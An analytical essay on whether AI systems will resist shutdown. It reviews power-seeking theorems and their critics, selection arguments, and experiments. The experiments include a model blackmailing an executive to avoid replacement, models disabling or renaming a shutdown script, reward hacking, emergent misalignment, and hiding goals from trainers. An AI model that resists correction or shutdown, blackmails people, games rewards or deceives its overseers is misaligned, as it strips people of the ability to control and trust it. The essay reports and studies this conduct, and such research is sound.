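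These examples show that the result is very general, but also that "tends to seek power" can mean very little. A player who picks at random survives most of the time, but he has no motive to survive and wouldn't give up a single pellet to do so. Russell worries about an agent that will go to some trouble to keep running, and counting settings doesn't measure how much trouble an agent will go to.

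Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful. This is plausible, because a method that produced the same behaviour whatever the reward would be of little use. But developers choose the goal, and even a method that could be aimed at a thousand dangerous goals and one safe goal does no harm if they reliably choose the safe one and the system really learns it. Whether those two conditions will hold is much the same question that Bengio, in 2019, thought the debate depended on.

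In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli mention Turner's doubt that a reward function describes what a trained system pursues. This doubt weakens the case for applying the earlier theorem to trained systems. If a system isn't maximising any reward function, we can't predict what it will do from the share of reward functions that favour staying on. The retargetability result is less affected, because it requires only that changing the reward changes the system's behaviour in the right way. Somebody would still have to show that this holds for a real training method and a real off switch.

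### Situations that never came up in training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address part of Turner's doubt by distinguishing the reward used in training from the goal the agent learns. They assume that the agent learns some goal, modelled as a reward function, and that this goal would have produced the same behaviour in every situation the agent met in training.

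Many goals can pass that test. In the game CoinRun, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" therefore fit its training equally well. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put an agent in a new state from which it can shut down or carry on. Their proof also swaps rewards, but here the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, whereas it can return to some other states again and again. Suppose a reward one step later counts 90% as much. Staying in a state forever is then worth ten times that state's reward per step. If shutdown is worth 10 and a state where the agent can stay forever gives 0.5 per step, shutting down is worth more than staying on, 10 against 5. If the two rewards are swapped, staying on is worth more,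 100 against 0.5. The agent met neither state in training, so the swapped goal fits its training as well as the original does.

With n states of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with three such states the share is at least three-quarters. Apart from the agent's having a goal, Krakovna and Kramar's most important assumptions are that training picks at random among the goals that fit, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that it can't get back from the new state to any state it knew in training. They also assume that no reward is negative, because an agent that loses something with every step it keeps running may want to shut down to stop the losses.

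### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) asks whether any of this supports the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In his view, anyone who rejects the off switch as a remedy must show that it is hard to design an agent that pursues its goals competently but, when its actions would lead to existential catastrophe, shuts down on request and doesn't try to prevent the request. He argues that the existing arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence to show this, though he does not claim to have shown that designing such an agent is easy.

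Limiting the question to catastrophes matters because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. A system that runs a hospital has little to gain from a future without patients, though such a future would not ruin the goal of Omohundro's chess robot. But Thorstad's test may be too narrow for deciding whether a system is safe. The coffee robot disabled its off switch before making any coffee, when nothing was going wrong. An agent that resists shutdown in harmless cases could leave people with no way to switch it off by the time they need one.

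Thorstad also objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on may serve one goal and conflict with another, so we can't infer what the agent will do without knowing how it weighs them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

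The shutdown example shows how much difference a second goal makes. Suppose the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent adds a fixed amount b to the value of shutdown when people ask for it. If shutdown's own reward is u, the agent chooses shutdown when all N other outcomes are worth less than u + b. This has probability (u + b)ᴺ, or 1 once u + b reaches 1. Averaging over u gives a probability of b + (1 − bᴺ⁺¹)/(N + 1) that the agent shuts down when asked.

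| Value added to shutdown on request | 3 other outcomes | 9 other outcomes | 99 other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 30% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 60% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the agent accepts shutdown. With 99 other outcomes, even a modest respect for requests raises that share from 1% to 21%, so Thorstad is right that a second goal can overturn the forecast. But the agent accepts shutdown every time only if a request counts for as much as the whole range of its other rewards, and we can't learn from the theorems what value of b training will produce.

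Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals consistent with a model's training are equally likely. Suppose you find someone's pet albino snake unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. You have never faced this choice, but you have learned not to steal, so the number of other options barely affects the chance that you will walk away. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, that chance would be at most one half and would fall with each extra option. Thorstad cites evidence that current models learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may also do so in a new setting.

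This seems decisive against using n/(n + 1) as a forecast, and Krakovna and Kramar had themselves asked for work that relaxed the assumption. It is less reassuring about what trained agents will do, because the CoinRun agent also carried over something it had learned, and it was the wrong thing. Thorstad accepts that behaviour in unfamiliar situations is imperfect and that including plenty of shutdown requests in training might be safer. He also thinks that a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and the experiments on current models do not show that shutdown would be hard in catastrophic cases.

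### Random desires and dangerous means

Even if an agent's desires were random, it's not obvious that they would favour much of what Bostrom listed. Gallow tested this with decision theory and found that when an agent with random desires has just two options, each with fixed chances of leading to various outcomes, either is equally likely to be the better one. On that basis, the agent would be as likely to prefer shutdown as staying on. The one-in-four figure arises because an agent that stays on can choose again later.

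Gallow finds biases towards preserving one's desires, towards options that leave more choices for later, and towards options that leave less to chance. The last arises because an option that spreads its chances over many outcomes usually has a middling expected value, so it is seldom the best of many options. But he finds no bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results at best weakly support the prediction that machine superintelligence would probably end in existential catastrophe.

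Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to a different step, Bostrom's premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources *promotes* almost any goal. Whether it does depends on what promoting a goal means. Putting up an umbrella promotes staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Sharadin considers two philosophical accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports the premise. His objection bears more on Bostrom's informal argument than on the theorems, which are about which option has the highest value. But anyone who uses the theorems to argue that AI systems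 have reason to seize the world's resources has to answer it.

### Tarsney's defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the best defence of the basic idea. He thinks the idea contains some truth, but he isn't sure how much weight to give the larger argument for catastrophe. He drops the assumption that agents maximise a sum of rewards over time and lets them care about final outcomes in any way. In his model, an agent's position consists of the *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a chance to each possible outcome. A position confers more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

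He makes this precise in four ways and asks what a random agent would choose. A random agent has preferences and maximises its expected utility, but we know nothing about what it prefers.

| Notion of power | What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | Is more likely to choose the stronger |
| Interiority | Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to shift the chances in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the stronger |
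| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | Is more likely to choose the stronger |

Survival fits the first two notions. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so it is left with a single lottery. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and could usually get others as well. In the four-outcome example, an agent that stayed on could then also bring about the outcome of shutdown, so staying on would never leave it worse off. If it tossed a coin when it liked that outcome best, it would stay on seven times in eight rather than three in four. If it could shift the probabilities of the outcomes in every direction, it would almost always strictly prefer to survive.

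Tarsney calls this an idealisation, and it is an unrealistic one when people are trying to switch the AI off. A robot that refuses to shut down can't get back the future in which it complied, even if it then does nothing. People may respond to the refusal by attacking it or by never trusting its successors.

Gallow warned that we could define power in a way that makes it valuable by definition. Tarsney answers that his results, though mathematically simple, also show that agents will make sacrifices for power. Under interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of something bad to gain the stronger position. The player in the Pac-Man example who picks at random has no such motive.

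But Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome prefers the first position, which guarantees it will be satisfied, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing how easily such agents are satisfied.

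Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind. Tarsney thinks his results may predict little in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. They predict more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. So the argument is strongest for the superhuman systems that worry Russell, and weaker for an agent that people and other systems can easily keep in check.

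Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's.

An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should think it equally likely to enjoy seeking power. That is fair for an unknown agent, but developers aren't choosing blindly. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he accepts that their values may make them averse to seeking power. He is right that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry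 about, but his theorems don't establish that probability.

Other defenders think training may favour goals that lead to power seeking, rather than produce goals at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this could happen. A system with such a goal behaves well in training because it predicts that its supervisors would penalise anything else. Its good behaviour earns high reward, which strengthens the goal. Once the system detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly. If this is right, Thorstad's objection to treating goals as random doesn't help the sceptics, because training makes dangerous goals more likely than random selection would. But this is a conjecture about how training shapes a system, and we can't settle it by counting reward functions.

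## Whether resistance needs a mind, an instinct or only training

All these arguments rest on the assumption that a machine can have goals. The philosopher John Searle denied this in October 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. He had long held that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them, and he wrote that superintelligent computers would have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle granted that a person could program robots to kill, but he rejected the idea of computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us" (quoted in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, 2014). He reached the same conclusion as LeCun and Zador, but he argued from a theory of mind instead of from evolution.

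### Malice and behaviour

Searle agreed that if a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, nobody needs to care whether it is conscious. But he argued that if people fear being destroyed by a maliciously motivated superintelligence, the malice has to be real, and that nothing without consciousness can have real malice.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that the danger of AI comes from its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe even though nobody suspected them of malice. Hibbard argued that computers would be a great danger if they ran the whole world economy and served as companions to every human. Without any malice, they might distort their own observations or modify the people whose approval they are supposed to earn.

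Hibbard is right about shutdown. The coffee robot disabled its switch because 100 cups is more than 18.9, and a machine that Searle would call mindless can make that comparison. Even if Searle is right about consciousness and we should stop saying that the robot wants to deliver coffee, its owner still won't be able to turn it off.

Hibbard is less fair when he attacks Searle's remark that behaviour is irrelevant if the inner processes are wrong. The remark makes sense in context, because Searle was discussing attempts to build an artificial brain. Inner processes also matter for safety, because they determine what a system will do in situations that nobody has tried. Someone who fears death tries to avoid it at home, on the road and in hospital, whereas a program that prints "please don't switch me off" might do nothing else to prevent it. A sceptic can therefore leave consciousness out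 and argue only that AI systems have no motive consistent enough to make them resist whenever someone tries to switch them off.

### HAL 9000 and the chess engine

In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills members of its crew to avoid being disconnected. He thinks audiences find HAL believable because until recently the only goal-directed agents anyone knew were products of natural selection. Evolution favours whatever helps an organism to reproduce, which nearly always requires staying alive. In his view, a program's goals apply only within its task and only while it runs, so a chess engine doesn't resist a reboot even when it is about to deliver checkmate.

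Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off, but real chess engines don't, partly because they can only choose chess moves and their input contains nothing about the computer they run on. With those limits, an engine wouldn't resist no matter what its goal was. Boudry and Friederich similarly write in *The Selfish Machine?* that a chess program lacks *situational awareness*, meaning that it has no conception of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world. They add that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do have it. Chess engines show that great skill doesn't by itself produce a fear of being switched off, but we can learn little from them about an agent that can read its operator's email and edit the files it runs on.

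Boudry recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that people can change at any time. Developers might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero. The rule works in the coffee example, where tampering would then earn nothing and leaving the switch alone would earn 18.9 cups. It would even cover the locked cupboard, provided whoever assigns the reward recognises the lock as resistance.

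But Boudry writes about the goals "we encode" in AI systems, and developers don't encode the goals of a language model. They can apply his rule when they assign rewards in training, but then they have to find out what the model has learned. Boudry accepts that the model may be dangerous even if it has no mind. He writes that it can slip into role-play that works just like deception, and that this is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, which is close to Hibbard's position.

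### Selection by developers and users

LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not pass through natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, replies that AI systems are likely to go through it as companies and armies compete. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
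2. Later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

The conditions for natural selection don't include genes or bodies. AI agents can differ in their goals and abilities. Developers build new systems by modifying or imitating old ones, and customers run more copies of the ones that work well.

Hendrycks then describes how this could favour bad behaviour. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and a rival tells its agents not to get caught breaking it, the rival's agents have more options, so they will do better on some jobs and never worse. Other firms copy the rival or lose business. Agents that persuade their supervisors that an off switch is a needless liability will also last longer than agents that don't. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behaviour spreads their own design at other people's expense.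 They need no selfish intentions, just as a liver fluke needs none to make an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

To show that selection doesn't depend on biology, Hendrycks points to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are faithful, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures the trait and w is the number of copies each system leaves. The average of z changes by the covariance of z and w (how strongly they rise and fall together) divided by the average of w.

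Suppose half of all systems resist correction (z = 1) and half are docile (z = 0). If the resistant systems finish slightly more jobs, customers might run 1.1 copies of each resistant system and one of each docile one. The covariance between z and the number of copies is then 0.025, and the average number of copies is 1.05. The resistant share therefore rises by 0.025/1.05, or 2.4 percentage points, to 52.4%. After 25 generations at the same rates, it is 92%.

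Now suppose developers test every system before release and discard half of the resistant ones. A resistant system then leaves 0.55 copies on average, and the resistant share falls to 35% after one generation and 5% after five. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases.

This is Boudry and Friederich's main objection. They accept that AI development meets the three conditions but compare it to dog breeding. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, so many breeds are meek and obedient. An animal is usually defined as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people currently decide which AI systems get copied and released. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Hendrycks noted that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree, but say the difference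 is crucial for predicting whether an animal will bite.

They are right about that, so the three conditions alone don't support Hendrycks's forecast. But he also argues that competition will lead the breeders to keep agents with weak scruples because those agents make money. Boudry and Friederich accept that "domesticated" does not mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

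### Traits that breeders can't see

In the example above, developers need to discard only about 9% of the resistant systems to cancel their advantage. That should be easy if testing reveals which systems are resistant. But if resistant systems behave well in every test, developers will discard none of them, and the resistant share will climb to 92% as before.

Boudry and Friederich consider this possibility and call it circular. A system that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks selection alone produces resistance. But a system that has picked up any goal its developers would train away, selfish or not, has the coffee robot's reason to prevent reprogramming, and hiding the goal is one way to do so. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the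 scope of their paper and say they have not ruled out catastrophes from other kinds of deception. Their reassurance therefore covers only one source of resistance, selection over many generations.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure. In an earlier paper, which Boudry quotes at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they also objected to comparing AI with farm animals. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect their control over a cow, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and people can control animals because their own cognitive capacity is superior.

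Boudry again answers with the example of chess computers, which now play far better than humans but are no harder to control. He is right that capability does not create a motive to escape, though the example has the weakness already described as evidence about agents. His better reply is that an AI system that misbehaves will not last, since companies respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. Companies do this, but it works only on the misbehaviour they notice.

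The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an AI system whose internal numbers are public, and Müller and colleagues think this makes the situation more like ecology than husbandry. Online platforms may select for systems that keep users engaged or evade filters, and adversaries may select for systems that are good at attacking. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different tastes also bred crops and dogs without central control. If people select AI systems for harmful purposes, he argues, the harm comes from their intentions. That is true of a criminal who wants a system that can't be stopped, but a company that selects for engagement and also gets resistance to shutdown did not intend the resistance. Such cases count against the claim that AI is dangerous only if somebody builds it to seek power.

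Both sides think truly uncontrolled selection would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the result. Boudry answers that people still set the coding tests that decide which agents survive. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which AI systems broke into machines to copy themselves. They say this copying is not yet evolution but would allow evolution to begin.

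Selection of that kind would favour resistance to shutdown in particular. Suppose one in a thousand self-copying programs is good at hiding, and each clean-up deletes 90% of the ordinary programs but only half of those good at hiding. If the survivors copy themselves faithfully between clean-ups, about three-quarters of the programs left after five clean-ups will be good at hiding. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill all the bacteria. Boudry agrees, and thinks AI systems that reproduce in the wild are bound to appear eventually, though he expects an arms race like the one against computer viruses rather than a catastrophe.

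In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry finds it strange that people who worry about AI domination prefer instrumental convergence to natural selection, which is known to produce selfish creatures. But he considers only selection and deliberate programming, and omits what happens when developers train a single model.

### Imitation of people who want to live

A language model learns to predict text written mostly by people. In that text, people plead, bargain, lie and threaten when somebody is about to kill them, and so do fictional machines such as HAL. To predict such stories, a model has to learn what characters facing death tend to do. It can still continue these stories after developers have trained it as an assistant. If a situation closely resembles a thriller about a machine under threat, the most likely continuation may be resistance. When the model can also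 send email or run commands, it carries out that continuation instead of only describing it.

Boudry explains Anthropic's best-known experiment as mimicry of human self-preservation. Claude, working as an email agent at a fictional company, read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose him. Boudry calls the set-up ham-fisted because nearly every detail pointed towards blackmail. The messages described the replacement as an irreversible erasure, and sympathetic colleagues mourned the system as if it were a friend about to die. *Instrumental succession* also calls mimicry the more compelling explanation of such cases, and adds that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which AI systems would acquire instrumental drives.

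If Boudry is right, this experiment is poor evidence that Claude had worked out, as the coffee robot did, that it must keep running to finish its job. But it is also poor evidence for his wider view that self-preservation has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Nobody at Anthropic programmed Claude to blackmail executives or to behave as if it feared death. On Boudry's own account, the behaviour came from ordinary training text and appeared when researchers wrote a scene that called for it. (LeCun, for his part, counts imitation of people among the reasons why language models are unsafe.)

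If a model resists shutdown because it is playing a part, it should resist more when the scene is dramatic, even if shutdown would not interfere with its task. If it resists because it is reasoning about its task, it should do so whenever shutdown would leave the work unfinished, even if the announcement is undramatic. Some findings fit both explanations. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models, found that models resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again. Playing a part could explain this, because characters in stories fear permanent death. Reasoning about the task could also explain it, because permanence raised the coffee robot's gain from disabling its switch from 5 cups to 81.1.

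A later Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train the behaviour out. Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude on many examples of AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI, and that the blackmail rate in its test fell from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models blackmail rarely or never on the original test. If stories about desperate characters had taught the model to resist, other stories should weaken the habit. The rate did fall, but the training combined stories with principles, so we can't tell how much the stories contributed.

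Chin notes that Anthropic still found other misconduct in high-stakes tests, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud, and he infers that the same underlying motive will appear in another form. That inference goes too far, because a model that helps with fraud need not be protecting itself or its goal. The retraining shows that developers can greatly reduce a harmful behaviour once they know about it, but not whether Claude lost a general tendency to resist or only learned how to behave in scenarios like this one.

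### Reward for finished tasks

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, and often reward only the correct final answer. Chin reports that Palisade suggests this could teach a model to get around obstacles, including instructions.

Suppose that a model sometimes meets an obstacle during training, such as a missing permission. At first it works round the obstacle in 5% of cases and otherwise stops to report it. A workaround finishes the task 60% of the time. Finishing earns a reward of 1, while stopping or failing earns nothing. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a workaround by e raised to the difference in expected reward, or e^0.6, which is about 1.82. The model will then work round 51% of obstacles after five rounds and 95.5% after ten.

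The arithmetic here is the same as for selection among AI systems, with behaviours in place of systems and reward in place of customers. This gives some support to those critics of LeCun and Zador who regard training as a kind of selection. The example also assumes less about the model than the coffee argument did. The coffee robot had to predict that being switched off would prevent it from fetching later cups. The model in this example only repeats what earned reward, so it doesn't have to predict anything or value its own survival.

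The argument is weakest where it moves from ordinary obstacles to shutdown. A script that is about to end the session is like a missing permission in that both keep the model from finishing its task, but it differs in an important way if a person has said that the script must run. A model might learn to remove every kind of obstacle, or it might learn that an instruction to stop is not an obstacle. Thorstad's example of the albino snake suggests that models can learn distinctions like this, while the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun shows that they can learn the wrong one.

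Developers can also change what they reward. If the reward for obeying an instruction to stop is 0.7 in the example, the expected reward for a workaround is 0.1 lower than that, and the share of workarounds falls from 5% to about 2% after ten rounds. LeCun could fairly call this ordinary engineering, but someone has to think of including instructions to stop in the training tasks and score the responses correctly.

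The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. Palisade compared finished models from different companies, and those models differed in many ways besides how their developers had rewarded them. Chin takes the large differences between companies as a sign that the behaviour comes from particular training choices rather than from language models as such. That seems right, but many training choices could be responsible. A direct test would train two copies of one model, rewarding one only for finishing tasks and the other also for stopping on request, and then try to shut both down. If Palisade's suggestion is correct, training a model to be persistent can make it resist shutdown even if nobody asked for that.

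### Cheating that spreads

Rewarding results can teach a model to cheat as well as to persist. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in training or testing without doing what the score is meant to measure. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program may find out which lists the tests will use and write a program that only prints the sorted versions of those lists. The program passes the tests, the model is rewarded, and training makes this kind of solution more likely.

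If a model learns only to cheat on tests of sorting programs, the harm is limited to people who want those programs. The larger worry is that practice at cheating could also strengthen a general tendency to act like the sort of character who cheats, because training adjusts the same internal numbers that the model uses for everything it does. Such a character might lie about its work, interfere with its supervisors or resist being switched off.

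Evidence suggests that narrow training can have broad effects of this kind. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues in which training on insecure computer code made models misbehave in areas unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It is less clear how often reward hacking produces it.

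In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in programming tasks and another on examples without hacking. Both copies scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment. The researchers suspected subtler effects, so they tested for deception with three further sets of prompts, and they report that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behaviour. They also found that a pattern of internal activity they associate with a "toxic persona" was stronger in the copy that had learned to hack, even on prompts where its answers were harmless. They read this as suggestive evidence that the pattern could give early warning of misalignment.

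This gives the worry limited support. The researchers induced the cheating on purpose by choosing examples of it, but nobody specified the change beyond programming. That change was small, and neither the main score nor the toxic persona measures resistance to shutdown.

Copying examples of cheating also differs from discovering that cheating earns reward. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, is about discovery. Ye and colleagues cite it as a case in which broad side effects arose from reinforcement learning. That makes the worry more relevant to how companies train their models, since reinforcement learning is where a model would find a hack that nobody had shown it.

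### Side effects that people can't see in the data

Ye and colleagues wanted a large supply of training data with effects that nobody would expect from reading it. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, and searched for small datasets of about 150 questions and answers that would produce each behaviour without looking suspicious. One method was an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly edited descriptions of datasets and a scoring program kept the best ones. Deliberate selection by people can therefore produce resistance too, if they select for it.

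The test for resistance used 80 prompts. Most told the model that it would soon be shut down, paused or replaced, sometimes with one last unrelated task. The rest asked how it felt about being shut down or pressed it to confirm that it didn't mind. Another model scored each answer from 0 (accepting the news) to 1 (clear resistance, such as arguing to stay on, bargaining or trying to make the user feel guilty). Before the extra training, the small model used in the search (Qwen3-1.7B) averaged below 0.06, so it had almost no tendency to object.

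The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets for the eight behaviours, and 6,575 of them, including at least 517 for each behaviour, still worked when a stronger model rescored the answers. Most of the datasets (72%) also had their effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues trained, including one eight times as large as the original. The effects therefore seem to depend largely on the data and not on a quirk of one small model.

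People were bad at spotting these effects. Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to pick the behaviour each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. A developer who checks training data for dangerous content by reading it could easily miss datasets like these.

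The most surprising result is that 67% of the 64 datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, although the search had optimised only eight of them for this effect. Since 67% is 43 datasets, at least 35 of the 56 optimised for something else also increased resistance.

Ye and colleagues believe they got this result because training on their datasets made the model more willing to engage with questions about being shut down. The original model often answered such questions with disclaimers or stock refusals. If they are right, some of the resistance may have existed before that training but been hidden by the stock answers, which would fit the view that models pick it up from human writing. The 67% figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a dataset could count if the average score was clearly above the original level and as few as three of the 80 answers showed some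 resistance.

The 56 datasets came from searches for behaviours such as threatening users or acting distressed, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary training data would have this effect. Some datasets did not produce their effect again when Ye and colleagues retrained the model on them. Each test was a single exchange in which the model could only talk. Pleading to stay on is very different from disabling a switch, though an agent with the right tools could do both.

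The experiment weakens the idea that a model will act as if it has a survival drive only if a developer deliberately builds one in. Someone did want the eight datasets aimed at resistance to produce it, but training data can also change how a model behaves without containing anything like the new behaviour. One of the datasets for acting distressed consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it answers criticism with repeated apologies. If such data can make a model sound upset, the tone in which a model pleads not to be shut down doesn't show whether anyone designed it to plead, or whether Searle was wrong about its having a mind.

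Something similar has happened outside an experiment, though with dishonesty instead of resistance to shutdown. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest, a problem discovered only after release. Anthropic used what it had learned to improve the training of the next version, Opus 4.8. LeCun could cite this as another case of engineers correcting a mistake, and Boudry could cite it as an example of domestication. Russell could answer that the correction depended on the model not resisting it.

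## Tests of whether AI models let themselves be shut down

The small model that Ye and colleagues trained to resist shutdown could only talk about resisting. To see what models would do if they could interfere with a shutdown, Palisade Research gave them tasks on a computer that also contained the script for switching them off.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems, for example because it had disabled the script.

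Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when the researchers gave no instruction about it. He does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no information suggesting that a shutdown would do anything but interrupt it.

The results changed greatly when the user's message also told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 then resisted in 0% of trials and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its current task lowered the rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

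Schlatter and colleagues also found that an instruction to allow shutdown consistently worked worse in the system prompt, where the company running a model usually sets standing rules, than in the user's message. They call this surprising, since the system prompt is supposed to carry more weight. An operator who relies on a standing rule to allow shutdown may therefore have chosen the less effective place for it.

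The highest rate of resistance in the study's abstract, 97%, comes from trials in which the researchers had explicitly told the model not to interfere with the shutdown mechanism. That instruction was probably in the system prompt, because Thorstad gives no rate above 72% for trials with the instruction in the user's message. If so, it didn't reduce that model's resistance, since the three models resisted in at most 95% of trials without the instruction.

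### Unclear priorities

After Palisade first reported this behaviour, a team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the test to find the cause. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a version in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fetch maths problems until it received the message "Done", and only then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down. If the model made that request, it would lose its work because it had not yet submitted any answers.

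The team ran each of the following versions 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Gemini accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Warning only | 7% |
| User's message also says to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| User's message says that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

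These percentages are not comparable with Palisade's. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, whereas Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure. Many of the failures behind the 93% in the first row were attempts to submit answers early, save results or read the shutdown script, some of which an operator might not mind. In the second version, Gemini sometimes went further and renamed the script or removed the script's permission to run. Whenever it failed to comply in that version, it mentioned in its written reasoning the unfinished task or the progress it was about to lose.

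Google DeepMind concluded that the resistance came from unclear priorities, and that the test gives little evidence of a wish to survive for its own sake. The same clarified instructions stopped all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials. Even after a perfect score in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. The team accepts that resistance might reappear with more trials or a modified set-up.

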